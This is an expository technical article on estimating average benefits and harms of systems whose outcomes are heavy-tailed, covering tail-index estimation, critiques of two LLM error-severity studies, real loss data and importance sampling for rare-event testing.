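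If each of a system's decisions carried an additional one-in-a-billion chance of losing $10 billion, the expected value per decision would fall by $10, but 99.9% of million-decision trials would look exactly the same. Making the loss rarer and proportionally larger keeps the $10 fall, while making the chance that a trial will include the loss as small as we like. As *Impossible Inference in Econometrics* (2016) summarizes it, distributions with one mean closely approximate any distribution with a different mean. Müller notes in *A More Robust t-Test* (2020) that this result holds even if every moment is finite, so ruling out power laws does not avoid the problem.

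If an evaluation records benefits and harms separately, the amounts in each record are never negative. It is then possible to calculate a lower confidence limit for each mean, but not a useful upper limit without further restrictions. Chen (2023) explains why there is no such upper limit in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (2026) develops tests that require only non-negative outcomes and allow infinite variance.

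Data alone can put a lower bound on a system's average benefit or average harm, but not an upper bound. We therefore need information from outside the sample to show either that the system is worth using, which requires an upper bound on its average harm, or that it isn't, which requires an upper bound on its average benefit.

In principle, a known maximum is enough to calculate a valid confidence interval for an average, but the interval can be wide. *A triply efficient finite-sample confidence interval for bounded means* (2026) studies an interval for bounded outcomes, based on a test of Gaffke's that Vlassis and Thomas proved valid in 2026. If n decisions produce no loss, and no loss can exceed B, the expected harm could still be as high as about 3B/n at 95% confidence. For the three-outcome system, this limit is $120 per decision after 10,000 decisions without a loss. Lowering it to $1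 would take 1.2 million such decisions.

### How normal-theory tests fail in A/B experiments

Online companies face a milder version of this problem daily. In an A/B test, they show a new feature to one random group of users and the old version to another, then compare the two averages. The usual t-test assumes that the difference, divided by its standard error, is roughly normal.

*Beyond Normality* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption on a large video platform, where 5–10% of users upload 60–70% of the videos. Both groups were drawn from the same data, so any significant difference was a false alarm, and the treatment group was five times as large as the control group. A test at the 5% level should wrongly favour each group 2.5% of the time. With 9,000 users in total, it wrongly favoured the treatment about 5.0% of the time and the control 1.2%. The overall error rate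 of 6.2% looks tolerable, but errors in favour of approval were about four times as common as errors against it.

The bias arises because the smaller group more often misses the rare heavy users, which affects its average. If the treatment group were smaller, the bias would favour the old version. When the groups are the same size and the versions don't really differ, the skewness cancels out.

Gong and colleagues derive the sample size at which each error stays within one percentage point of its target. It is about 35,000 users for video uploads, or 51,000 by a simpler formula that uses only skewness. For some other measures, such as virtual gifts received, it reaches hundreds of millions. They also propose a correction to the test that uses skewness and kurtosis (a measure of tail weight based on fourth powers). They write that it keeps the error within one point even for much smaller samples.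 It does help, but their results show excesses of 1.6 points at 9,000 users and 1.3 at 12,000. The correction also requires a finite fourth moment, which a power law has only if α is above 4. A sample's kurtosis is always finite, so software will produce a corrected result even when the correction is invalid.

A valid test can still be too weak to be useful. In *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data*, Wang and Burke (2019) compared random groups of two million eBay customers each. The difference in average spending varied so much by chance that a test could detect only changes of about 7.5% or more, far larger than most new features produce.

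### Estimates that limit or model the extremes

Statisticians have several ways to make an average less erratic. To compare them, suppose a trial of 100,000 decisions by the three-outcome system contains the expected ten gains and two losses.

| Estimate | What it assumes | What it does to the extremes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | The mean exists | Keeps them all | −$2 |
| Trimming 0.1% at each end | The extremes are errors, or cancel out | Discards whole cases | +$1 |
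| Capping at ±$50,000 | Amounts beyond the cap matter little | Keeps the cases, discards the excess | +$5 |
| Median of means, 24 blocks | Independent cases, finite variance or slightly less | Ignores a tail that reaches too few blocks | +$1 |
| Semiparametric | Each tail follows a standard model and has a finite mean | Replaces them with the model | None, as two losses are too few to fit |

All three robust estimates have the wrong sign. The plain average is right only because this trial happens to contain the expected number of each rare outcome.

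Trimming makes sense when extreme values are likely to be mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. Müller distinguishes such mistakes from extreme values that belong to the population, as they do here. According to *Optimal Linear Regression Without a Variance* (2026), if the cut-off for trimming depends on the sample size and the desired confidence, the error shrinks at the best possible rate even when the variance is infinite. But the error may still be large in any affordable trial.

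Applying the same cap to benefits and harms removes a larger share of the mean from whichever has the heavier tail. For a Pareto tail, a cap at 1,000 times the minimum removes 21% of the mean if the tail index α is 1.2 and 2% if α is 1.5. If α is 1.2 for harms and 1.5 for benefits, the cap removes about ten times as large a share of the harm as of the benefit.

Capping can also create false positives. Wang and Burke simulated 500 comparisons between identical groups, using a significance level that should produce about 50 false positives. They got 79 when they capped each group at its own 99th percentile and 46 when they used one cap for both groups. The best cap rose with both the sample size and the size of the true effect, so an evaluator needs a rough idea of the effect's size before choosing a cap.

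The median-of-means estimator divides the data into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of those averages. In the trial above, at most 12 of the 24 blocks can contain a rare outcome. The others average exactly $1, so the median is $1. Lugosi and Mendelson prove that with about 8 × log(1/δ) blocks, the error exceeds σ√(32 × log(1/δ)/n) with probability at most δ, where σ is the standard deviation and the logarithm is natural. For 95% confidence, that means 24 blocks and an error bound of about $58 in this trial, so an estimate of +$1 when the true mean is −$2 is well within the bound.

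At 95% confidence, this bound is about twice as wide as the one for the plain average, and it is narrower only above about 99.4%. Newer estimators have tighter bounds. *Optimal Estimators for Heavy-Tailed Mean Estimation via Convex Analysis* (2026) reports that one by Lee and Valiant comes close to the normal margin of error even when the variance is unknown. But the margin still depends on σ, which a short trial of the three-outcome system will probably underestimate.

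Semiparametric estimates are the most promising of these methods for a system with two heavy tails, because they are meant to measure the extremes instead of suppressing them. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (Taddy, Lopes and Gardner, 2016) applied one to weekly spending in 174 groups of eBay users, each with 1 to 30 million people. In a typical group, fewer than 0.05% of users spent more than $2,000, but they accounted for 20% of spending. Two thirds of the groups had tails so heavy that the fitted variance was infinite. In that case the usual standard errors are too small, and the bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the data, also fails.

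Their method uses the raw data below a threshold u. Above it, they fit a generalized Pareto distribution, the standard model for how far outcomes exceed a high threshold, with scale s and shape ξ. The average outcome above the threshold is u + s/(1 − ξ). This method discards no part of the tail and allows for outcomes larger than any in the sample, but the estimated average is very sensitive to ξ. For a given s, raising ξ from 0.5 to 0.8 multiplies the average excess by 2.5, and raising it to 0.9 multiplies it by 5. Because the method restricts ξ to values below 1, it assumes that the mean exists and cannot show that it doesn't.

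Taddy and colleagues improved their estimates by borrowing information about ξ from other groups of users. They reasonably assumed that a small change to a website hardly affects who makes very large purchases. Borrowing the shape of a harm tail from a benefit tail would be much harder to justify. Müller's test fits the two tails separately, using the eight largest and eight smallest outcomes and treating the average of the rest as normally distributed. It controls false alarms much better than the t-test in moderately large samples, but it assumes finite variance. It also fits the harm tail to ordinary decisions if the eight worst outcomes are all ordinary, as they would be in most short trials of the three-outcome system.

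## Measuring how heavy each tail is

The tail index determines whether a mean exists, how fast an average converges and how much a cap removes. An evaluator should estimate it separately for benefits and harms, because a pooled estimate can match neither tail. In the earlier example of two Pareto tails starting at $1,000, the index was 1.5 for benefits and 1.2 for harms, and benefits were three times as common. Pooling the amounts would give an estimate of about 1.4, making the harm tail look lighter than it is.

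The procedure below uses three plots and two estimates, first for the benefits and then for the harms. The methods assume independent cases, so a faulty update that hurts a thousand customers should count as one large harm, not a thousand small ones.

### Three plots

A survival plot shows the estimated probability of reaching each amount, with both axes logarithmic. When the n amounts are sorted from largest to smallest, k/n estimates the probability of reaching the k-th largest. A power law gives a straight line with slope −α. In the example, a tenfold increase in size makes benefits 32 times rarer but harms only 16 times rarer. An exponential tail bends down ever more steeply. If the line is straight only above some size, that size is a first guess at the threshold for the later steps.

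A line that looks straight is weak evidence of a power law. *Are your data really Pareto distributed?* (2013) plots 500 random values from a lognormal distribution with σ = 1, which is not a power law. The 118 values above 2 still look like one, both on this plot and on the mean-excess plot described below. Telling the two distributions apart on a mean-excess plot takes more than 10,000 values on average.

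Another plot shows, after each new case, the largest amount so far as a share of the sum of all amounts so far. If the mean is finite, this share tends towards zero. If the mean is infinite, new largest cases keep pushing it back up. With α = 0.7, the total is on average only about 3.3 times the largest case, however many cases there are. The share can fall slowly even when the mean is finite. A thousandfold increase in cases cuts it about tenfold if α is 1.5 and only about threefold if α is 1.2. A high share in a short trial therefore doesn't prove that the mean is infinite. Repeating the plot with squared amounts gives a similar check on whether the variance is finite.

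The mean excess at a threshold u is the average of x − u over all amounts x above u. For an exponential tail, it is the same at every threshold. For a Pareto tail with α above 1, it equals u/(α − 1), so its plot against u is a rising straight line. At a threshold of $10,000, it would be $20,000 for the example's benefits and $50,000 for its harms. The right-hand end of the plot depends on very few cases, so a common remedy is to ignore the highest five to ten thresholds. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, warn that the plot does not work when the mean is infinite. The true mean excess is then infinite at every threshold, but the mean excess calculated from a sample is always finite.

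### The Hill estimate

The Hill estimate turns the slope of the survival plot into a number. For the k amounts above a threshold u, it is

α̂ = k / Σ ln(xᵢ/u),

and its standard error is about α̂/√k. Suppose an evaluator has recorded five harms above $10,000: $12,000, $15,000, $22,000, $40,000 and $150,000. The logarithms of their ratios to $10,000 add up to 5.47, so α̂ is 5/5.47, or about 0.9, with a standard error of 0.4. These data can't settle whether the mean is finite. Without the $150,000 harm, the estimate would be about 1.4.

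Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007), in *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, recommend this kind of estimate over fitting a line to a histogram on log scales. They simulated 10,000 values with a tail index of 1.5. Lines fitted to two such histograms gave indices of 0.39 and 0.19, which would wrongly imply an infinite mean, while the Hill formula gave 1.50. (They report the exponent of the probability density, which is one more than the tail index used here. Confusing the two can also turn a finite mean into an infinite one.)

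The threshold should be high enough to exclude ordinary cases that don't follow the power law, but low enough to leave sufficient cases for an estimate. The standard approach is to calculate the estimate for many values of k, plot the results and look for a level stretch. Chen and Wang suggest using the largest 1–5% of cases as a rough guide. For the cost of fighting wildfires in Alberta, the estimated index levels off at about 0.85 when roughly the largest 5% of fires are included. The plot for AT&T's share price has no level stretch. In such cases, an evaluator should not report a single index.

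### The generalized Pareto fit

The Hill formula always gives a positive index, so it will produce a power law even from data that don't follow one. The generalized Pareto distribution is more flexible, because its shape ξ can also be zero or negative. For the excess y over a threshold u, it gives

P(X − u > y | X > u) = (1 + ξy/s)^(−1/ξ),

where s is the scale. At ξ = 0 this becomes an exponential. Extreme value theory shows that excesses over a high enough threshold approach this form for a very wide range of distributions. Software usually finds s and ξ by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed excesses most probable.

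If the model holds above u, it also holds above any higher threshold with the same ξ, so the estimate of ξ should stay roughly level as the threshold rises. In *Pricing the DeFi Tail*, Bundi (2026) applies this by testing thresholds from the median to the 90th percentile and choosing the highest at which ξ is stable to within 0.30, provided that at least 20 losses and 10% of the data lie above it.

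This flexibility makes the estimate of ξ less precise. Its standard error is about (1 + ξ)/√k, compared with ξ/√k for the Hill method. To have an 80% chance of detecting that the example's two tails differ, an evaluator needs about 320 cases above the threshold in each tail with the Hill method and about 1,700 with the generalized Pareto fit.

### Severity slopes in ERRORQUAKE

Two 2026 studies of language models reach opposite conclusions about whether such estimates are useful for comparing systems. Wang (2026), in *ERRORQUAKE*, put 10,000 factual questions to each of 21 models whose weights anyone can download. Other models graded the answers from 0 (correct) to 4 (major fabrication) in half-point steps. Wang then fitted a formula that seismologists use for earthquakes,

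log₁₀(number of errors graded m or higher) = a − bm.

If b is 1, errors become ten times rarer with each full grade. A smaller b means severe errors are relatively more common. The grades stop at 4 and are not amounts of harm, so b isn't a tail index.

Based on human-consensus scores, 85 of the 210 pairs of models had error rates within five percentage points of each other but clearly different slopes (the slopes' 95% confidence intervals did not overlap). Based on the model judges' grades, the count was 31. Wang concludes that evaluators should report the slope, b, alongside the error rate.

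Wang also set pass marks in advance and reported several failures. Slopes from easy questions were supposed to predict the number of severe errors on hard ones. The predicted and actual counts had a rank correlation of 0.44, against a required 0.75, and only 4 of the 21 predictions were within a factor of 1.5. Merging the nine grades into seven or five changed the ranking of models substantially, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.16 against a required 0.85. A correction for overly harsh judges narrowly failed, at 0.847.

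The choice of cutoff is a more serious problem, because it can reverse the comparison between models. Wang fits each model's slope, b, above whichever cutoff fits that model best. Among 14 models of conventional design, the larger ones tended to have heavier tails, with a correlation of −0.56 between size and b. When every model had a cutoff of 1.5, the correlation was +0.84, so the larger ones tended to have lighter tails. Wang's explanation is that larger models make fewer small slips, but fabrications make up more of their remaining errors. That may be true, but it means two slopes are comparable only if they cover the same grades.

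In Wang's main example they apparently don't. DeepSeek-V3.2 and Ministral-14B both answered 58.6% of questions wrongly, with slopes of 0.66 and 1.12, so DeepSeek seems to have much the heavier tail. But on the full set of questions, the method fitted DeepSeek's slope to all 5,548 of its errors and Ministral's to the 231 graded 2.5 or higher, about 4% of its total. Wang's estimates of errors per million questions, from a 4,000-question subset, look quite different:

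| Grade | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Ministral-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 or higher | 150,125 | 208,218 |
| 2 or higher | 69,424 | 99,975 |
| 2.5 or higher | 11,028 | 18,291 |
| 3 or higher | 4,261 | 4,260 |
| 3.5 or higher | 501 | 752 |

The model with the supposedly lighter tail makes at least as many errors as the other at every level shown. At grade 3 or higher, the rates correspond to 17 errors for each model.

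Wang's broader claim, that errors can differ in severity even when accuracy is equal, has better support. Without fitting any slope, a comparison of how many errors reached grade 3 found significant differences in 58 pairs with matched accuracy. Some of these differences may come from the grading, since in a small pilot the judges labelled answers severe about five times as often as a human rater did.

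### Zhou's protocol

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, asks a narrower question. If two models have nearly the same average toxicity, and nearly the same average over their worst tenth of answers, does ξ still distinguish them? Zhou preregistered the rules, which means fixing them before the main runs. A comparison must pass five checks:

- The two means agree within a set margin.
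- The averages of the worst tenth agree within a set margin.
- Each model has at least 500 scores above the threshold.
- The generalized Pareto distribution passes a goodness-of-fit test for both models.
- Moving the threshold by two percentile points changes each ξ by less than 0.05.

The two shapes then count as different only if their confidence intervals don't overlap and the estimates differ by more than 0.10.

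A pilot compared Qwen2.5-3B with a copy that received slightly distorted input. With 2,000 prompts each, the estimated ξ was 0.69 for the original and 0.97 for the copy, a difference of 0.28. Both fits passed the goodness-of-fit test, but only 100 scores in each run lay above the 95th percentile, so the standard error of the difference was about 0.26. With 30,000 prompts, the estimates were 0.907 and 0.916, and the difference shrank to 0.009.

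Zhou gives a formula for the number of cases above the threshold that each system needs:

k ≥ 2(z₁ + z₂)²(1 + ξ)²/d²,

where d is the difference in ξ to be detected. For a test at the 5% level with an 80% chance of success, z₁ is 1.96 and z₂ is 0.84. Detecting a difference of 0.10 between tails with ξ near 0 takes about 1,570 cases each, or 31,400 prompts if 5% of scores exceed the threshold. If ξ is near 1, it takes four times as many. This is a minimum, because Zhou's own pass rule is stricter than the test behind the formula. Few records of real harm contain thousands of extreme cases, so small differences in ξ between harm tails will usually be undetectable.

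The larger runs raised a different problem, because their toxicity scores are probabilities from the Detoxify classifier and can't exceed 1. At the 95th percentile, all four models in the study seemed to have very heavy tails, with ξ between 0.9 and 1.2, but three of the four fits failed the goodness-of-fit test. Zhou then replaced each score p with its logit, ln(p/(1 − p)), which has no upper limit. At the 99th percentile of the transformed scores, all four fits passed and ξ lay between −0.18 and 0, so Zhou concludes that the true tails are light.

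That conclusion goes too far. A score with a maximum of 1 can't have a heavy tail in the strict sense, but most of these scores were far below 1, where the logit is almost the same as the logarithm. Taking logarithms turns any power law into an exponential, with ξ = 0, so the transformation would have made a real power law look light-tailed too. Tail heaviness depends on the scale, and neither of these scales measures harm. The logit is reasonable for studying a classifier's output, but an evaluator who wants the tail of dollar losses should fit the losses in dollars.

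Zhou also shows how easily searching over thresholds can produce a finding. At the 97th percentile, Qwen and Llama-3.1-8B differed by 0.139 with non-overlapping intervals. No pair passed at the 95th, 96th, 98th or 99th percentile, and the result failed the stability check.

The negative result doesn't show that the two shapes are the same. Only that pair matched on both averages at the 99th percentile, where its difference in ξ was 0.095, just under the required 0.10. The 99th percentile also leaves about 300 of 30,000 scores, fewer than Zhou's own minimum of 500.

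The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Wang calculates b as 0.434 divided by (the average grade above the cutoff − the cutoff + 0.25), so b is a restatement of average severity. Wang found that models matched only on error rate differ in severity. Zhou matched models on both error rate and average severity, and found no reliable remaining difference in the shape of the severity distribution.

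This suggests that an evaluator should first compare two systems by how many outcomes exceed fixed amounts, such as $10,000 and $1 million, and by the average excess over each amount. If the evaluator still needs an estimate of tail shape, they should choose the scale, the range of thresholds and the minimum number of cases in advance, use the same thresholds for both systems, and report the estimate with its interval at each threshold. To compare a system's benefit tail with its harm tail, the evaluator should use the same amounts in the same units, even if each tail also gets its own best-fitting threshold.

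### How heavy real losses are

Records of real losses usually cover many organisations and include only reported incidents. They can suggest how severe a harm may be once it happens, but not how often a particular system will cause one.

Maillart and Sornette (2008), in *Heavy-tailed distribution of cyber-risks*, studied 956 losses of personal data between 2000 and 2008, mostly in the United States. The sizes of breaches above about 70,000 identity records followed a power law with an index of 0.7 ± 0.1, and a more flexible distribution fitted no better in that range. With this index and no upper limit on breach size, the mean is infinite and the total number of records lost grows roughly as the number of breaches to the power 1.4. The index was about the same for businesses, schools, government agencies and medical organisations.

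*Data breaches in the catastrophe framework & beyond* (2019) estimates that the tail index for hacks fell from 0.6–0.7 before 2007 to 0.3–0.4 after 2015. The largest breaches were smaller than a pure power law would imply, and a lognormal fitted the data as well as a power law with a maximum did.

The cost of a breach may have a different tail index from the number of records, however. If cost grew only as the 0.7th power of the number of records, an index of 0.7 for records would become 1 for costs. Direct estimates of the index for companies' cyber losses are nevertheless similar to those for records, at 0.6–0.7 in the studies that Chen and Wang review. For banks' losses from fraud, errors and system failures, they report indices of 0.7–1.2 across eight business lines. Six of the eight estimates were below 1, but only two significantly so. Among benefits, the returns on certain technological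 innovations have comparable tails, with indices below 1.

Bundi's data cover decentralized finance (DeFi), which consists of financial services run by programs on a blockchain. He collected 1,075 losses from hacks, fraud and failures between 2020 and 2026, totalling $9.45 billion. The median was $0.5 million, the mean $8.8 million and the largest $624 million, or 6.6% of the total. His generalized Pareto fits are:

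| Sector | Losses | Above threshold | ξ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridges between blockchains | 61 | 20 | 1.87 | 0.58 to 3.18 |
| Derivatives | 71 | 25 | 1.45 | 0.42 to 2.38 |
| Lending | 207 | 21 | 0.75 | −0.28 to 1.50 |
| Exchanges | 341 | 51 | 0.72 | 0.18 to 1.15 |
| Stablecoins | 52 | 21 | 0.65 | −0.39 to 1.33 |
| Yield products | 222 | 23 | 0.61 | −0.22 to 1.24 |
| Other | 121 | 24 | 1.58 | 0.54 to 2.63 |

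Every interval for ξ in the table includes 1, so the data don't settle whether any sector has a finite mean, although Bundi describes the means for lending, exchanges, stablecoins and yield products as finite. Removing the largest lending loss lowers ξ for lending from 0.75 to 0.35. A lognormal also fits every sector about as well as the generalized Pareto.

In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) analyse 601 technical exploits and report a power law with an exponent of about 1.33. They cite a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the observed and fitted cumulative probabilities. They read the result, a gap of 0.150 with p < 0.001, as confirming the power law.

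The tiny p-value reported for the power law is evidence against it. In a goodness-of-fit test, the p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large between the data and the fitted model if the model is correct. Clauset and colleagues treat a power law as plausible only if p is above 0.1, so the power law fails their test. Elem and Talmon also do not say which convention they use for the exponent. The fitted mean is finite if 1.33 is the tail index, but infinite if 1.33 is the exponent of the density, because the tail index is then 0.33.

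Henderson, Solomko and colleagues (2026), in *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens*, apply the test correctly to more than 150 cyber incidents that each hit several insured companies. They find a tail index of 0.74 for the number of victims. The power law is plausible (p = 0.524) but not established, because a lognormal and a power law with a cutoff fit about equally well.

Rejecting a power law for the DeFi losses does not mean their tail is thin. Fewer than 50 of the 601 exploits that Elem and Talmon studied account for about 80% of the money lost.

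## Sampling rare cases on purpose

An evaluator who tests cases in the proportions in which they occur will test almost only ordinary ones. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calculates that estimating a small probability ε to within about 10% takes roughly 100/ε random tests, or 100 billion for a one-in-a-billion event. Importance sampling avoids most of these tests. The evaluator tests rare cases more often than they occur, then gives each of them less weight in the average.

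### The weighted estimator

Let p(x) be the probability of case x in real use, f(x) the value of the system's outcome in that case, and q(x) the probability that the evaluator picks x for a test. The distribution q is the proposal distribution. After drawing n cases from q, the evaluator calculates

estimate = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ) w(xᵢ), where the weight w(x) is p(x)/q(x).

A case that is 1,000 times as common in testing as in use therefore gets a weight of 1/1,000. The estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is the true expected value μ. Each test contributes Σ q(x) · f(x)p(x)/q(x) on average, which equals Σ f(x)p(x) = μ because q(x) cancels. This requires q(x) > 0 wherever f(x)p(x) ≠ 0.

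The variance of the estimate is

(1/n) [Σ (f(x)p(x))²/q(x) − μ²].

Because q(x) is in the denominator, the variance becomes very large if the tests neglect a case that matters.

Suppose a tester of the three-outcome system can recognize both rare kinds of case in advance and raises each to one test in ten:

| Case | Probability in use | Share of tests | Weight | Weighted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
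| Ordinary | 0.99988 | 0.8 | 1.25 | +$1.25 |
| Large gain | 1/10,000 | 0.1 | 0.001 | +$50 |
| Large loss | 1/50,000 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | −$80 |

The average weighted value is 0.8 × 1.25 + 0.1 × 50 − 0.1 × 80 = −$2, equal to the true average. The variance per test is 0.8 × 1.25² + 0.1 × 50² + 0.1 × 80² − 2², or about 890. So a standard error of $1 takes about 890 tests, compared with 3.45 million with ordinary sampling.

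The example overstates the benefit of importance sampling, because a tester who knew how common each kind of case was, and knew that all cases of a kind have the same outcome, would need only three tests. The method is useful when the tester can recognize cases in which something extreme might happen, and knows how common they are, but doesn't know what the system will do in them.

Calculating the weights also requires p(x). When a language model answers a fixed prompt, p(x) is available because the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. For a lending system, the evaluator must estimate p(x) from usage records, and running more tests won't correct an error in those records. If the records understate the frequency of the loss-making cases by more than a quarter, the three-outcome system will look profitable.

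### Why two tails need two proposals

The term Σ (fp)²/q in the variance is the average, over cases drawn from q, of the square of |f|p/q. An average of squares is never less than the square of the average, so this term can't fall below (Σ |f|p)². It reaches that minimum when |f|p/q is the same for every case. The ideal proposal therefore picks cases in proportion to their probability times the absolute value of their outcome (Llorente and Martino, 2025, *Optimality in importance sampling*).

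For the three-outcome system, Σ |f|p is 1 + 5 + 8 = 14. The ideal proposal assigns 1/14 of the tests to ordinary cases, 5/14 to large gains and 8/14 to large losses. Every test then has a weighted value of either +$14 or −$14. The average is still −$2, and the variance per test is 14² − (−2)² = 192.

No single proposal distribution can bring the variance below 192 here, because the estimate is a small difference between large positive and negative contributions. If every outcome had the same sign, the minimum would be zero. The more nearly the benefits and harms balance, the larger the minimum variance is relative to the answer.

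Owen and Zhou (2000), in *Safe and Effective Importance Sampling*, remove this limit by estimating the positive and negative parts separately, a method Owen (2025) restates in *Zero variance self-normalized importance sampling via estimating equations*. The evaluator estimates the averages of max(f, 0) and max(−f, 0) from two sets of tests, each with its own proposal, and subtracts the second average from the first. For the three-outcome system, the ideal benefit proposal has one ordinary case for every five large gains, and each test has a weighted value of exactly $6. The ideal harm proposal contains only losses, each with a weighted value of exactly $8, so the difference is −$2 with zero variance.

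Nobody can use those ideal proposals, because constructing them requires the averages that the tests are meant to find. But rough versions also work well. Suppose the benefit tests are half ordinary cases and half large gains, and a tenth of the harm tests go to harmless cases by mistake. The variance per test is then 16 for benefits and about 7 for harms. With 27 benefit tests and 18 harm tests, the standard error of the difference is about $1. So 45 tests with two imperfect proposals give about the same precision as 192 with the best possible single proposal.

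Separate estimation also fits the earlier recommendation to account for benefits and harms separately. Each average has its own standard error, so the evaluator can add tests for whichever is less certain.

Sometimes the evaluator knows only the relative frequencies of cases, for example that one is ten times as common as another. The usual remedy is self-normalized importance sampling, which divides the weighted total by the sum of the weights. In large samples, its lowest possible variance per test is the square of the average distance between an outcome and μ, which is 16² = 256 for the three-outcome system. This limit applies even if all outcomes are positive. Owen shows how to remove it by splitting the outcomes into those above and those below a trial value of the mean, sampling each side separately, and adjusting the trial value until the two sides balance.

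### Proposals for power-law tails

Importance sampling can also make the variance finite when ordinary sampling can't. Suppose harms follow a Pareto distribution with tail index α = 1.5, which has infinite variance. The ideal proposal distribution is proportional to the size of the harm, x, times its probability density, which gives another Pareto distribution with index α − 1 = 0.5. Harms more than 1,000 times the minimum occur in about 0.003% of real cases but would make up about 3% of the tests. Any Pareto proposal with an index below 2α − 2, which is 1 here, also gives finite variance.

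Owen warned in a 2018 lecture that if the proposal distribution has too light a tail, the weights can grow without limit and the variance can become infinite, even if it was finite under ordinary sampling.

To use a proposal of this kind, the tester must be able to produce cases of a chosen size, such as loan applications for very large amounts, and must know how often such cases occur. The tests can show how the system handles these cases, but they don't measure how often it will receive them. For the largest sizes, that frequency usually comes from a fitted tail. If α is 1.5 but the tester calculates the weights using 1.7, the estimated average harm will be 19% too low.

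### Mixtures and the cross-entropy method

Systems can fail in many ways, and a proposal aimed at one of them may miss the rest. Owen mentions work on an electricity grid with about 5,000 ways to fail. A mixture proposal gives each known kind of rare case its own component, and the tester picks a component at random, then picks a case from it. The weight should use the case's probability under the whole mixture, not just under the component that produced it, because this gives a lower variance.

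Including real use as a component of the proposal also makes sense. If a tenth of the tests come from ordinary use, q(x) is at least a tenth of p(x) everywhere, so no weight can exceed 10. Statisticians call this a defensive mixture. It uses a tenth of the budget and ensures that the proposal can sample every case that occurs in use, although it may sample some of them very rarely.

The cross-entropy method searches for a good proposal automatically. The evaluator chooses a family of proposals with adjustable settings and draws a first batch of cases. The evaluator then picks the settings that make the important cases in that batch most probable, after weighting, and repeats the process with a new batch. If no case in the batch is extreme enough, the evaluator lowers the threshold, for example to include the worst tenth of the batch, and raises it again in later rounds.

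The search can find one kind of failure and miss another. Owen tried it on two independent normal variables, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The method worked when failure meant that both exceeded 6. But when failure meant that at least one exceeded 6, there were two separate failure regions, and after ten rounds of 1,000 draws the proposal had moved towards only one of them. The estimate was about half the true probability. An evaluator who searched on the absolute size of outcomes could miss a whole tail in the same way, which is another reason to search for benefits and harms separately.

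### Multilevel splitting

Multilevel splitting needs no weights. It expresses a very small probability as a product of larger ones:

P(X ≥ x) = P(X ≥ L₁) × P(X ≥ L₂ | X ≥ L₁) × … × P(X ≥ x | X ≥ Lₖ),

where L₁ to Lₖ are increasing levels of harm below x. In the adaptive version, the evaluator runs 1,000 cases, keeps the worst 100 and takes the smallest harm among them as L₁. Copies of those 100 then replace the cases discarded. The evaluator varies the copies at random, rejecting any change that brings the harm below L₁, until they form a varied set of 1,000 cases that all reach L₁. The worst 100 of these give L₂, and so on. If it takes nine such steps to reach x, the estimated probability is 0.1⁹, or one in a billion.

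If the cases in every set were independent, 8,100 cases per level, or about 73,000 in total, would estimate this probability to within about 10%. Ordinary sampling would need 100 billion. Varied copies aren't independent, so a real run needs more than 73,000, but the required number still grows roughly with a power of the logarithm of the rarity rather than in proportion to the rarity itself. According to *SCARCE* (2026), engineers have long used a version of this method, called subset simulation, to estimate how often structures fail. The paper adapts the idea to testing language models.

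Splitting suits a system with two heavy tails because one run towards larger harms estimates the survival function at every level on the way, and a second run does the same for benefits. But it requires a measure that rises gradually as a case approaches disaster. The outcomes of the three-outcome system don't provide one, because none lies between +$1 and −$400,000. A tester would have to find an intermediate quantity, such as the amount of money exposed to a single error.

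### Audits stratified by stake

Many evaluators can't calculate probabilities for individual cases but can sort them by how much is at stake. In a stratified audit, they divide cases into groups, called strata, test some from each, and weight each group's average result by its share of real use. The proposal is then the number of tests in each group.

Suppose one decision in 1,000 in the three-outcome system is called "high-stakes", and 2% of these produce the $400,000 loss. Another one in 1,000 is called "promising", and 10% of these produce the $50,000 gain. All other decisions earn $1. The overall frequencies are the same as before, but the tester now knows which decisions can produce an extreme outcome, though not which ones will.

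The best allocation, called Neyman allocation, tests each group in proportion to its share of use times the standard deviation of its outcomes. These products are 0.001 × $56,000 = $56 for high-stake decisions, 0.001 × $15,000 = $15 for promising ones and zero for the rest. The variance of the estimate is the square of their sum, divided by the number of tests, so a standard error of $1 requires 71², or about 5,000, tests. Nearly 4,000 should be high-stake decisions. Sorting the cases into groups but still testing each in proportion to its use would save almost nothing, because it would still take about 3.4 million tests to reach the same standard error.

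Estimating the standard deviations from a pilot audit is risky when extremes are rare within a group. A pilot of 50 high-stakes decisions has a 36% chance of containing no loss. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation would be close to zero, and the formula would assign almost no further tests to the most dangerous group. It's safer to base the allocation on how much could be lost.

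A rough forecast of the stakes is enough, because a poor one wastes tests but doesn't bias the result, as long as every group gets some tests. *Importance Sampling and Stratification for Value-at-Risk* applies this idea to investment portfolios. Calculating a portfolio's exact loss in each market scenario is slow, so the method uses a quick approximation to decide which scenarios to sample more heavily.

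### Warning signs

When a few weights are much larger than the rest, the estimate depends on a handful of tests. The effective sample size measures this:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

The effective sample size equals the number of samples, n, if all the weights are equal, and approaches 1 if a single weight dominates. Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random length and an expected duration of about 18 days. He wants to estimate the probability that it takes more than 70 days. His first proposal distribution made every task four times as long on average. The 10,000 simulated projects had an effective sample size of 4.9, and one project had 43% of the total weight.

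Owen then lengthened only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project. With 200,000 simulations, the effective sample size was about 7,500 and the estimated probability was 0.0032%, with a relative standard error of about 1%. The variance was about 1,200 times lower than with ordinary sampling. An earlier run of 10,000 ordinary simulations had, by chance, included two such delays, which would have put the probability about six times too high.

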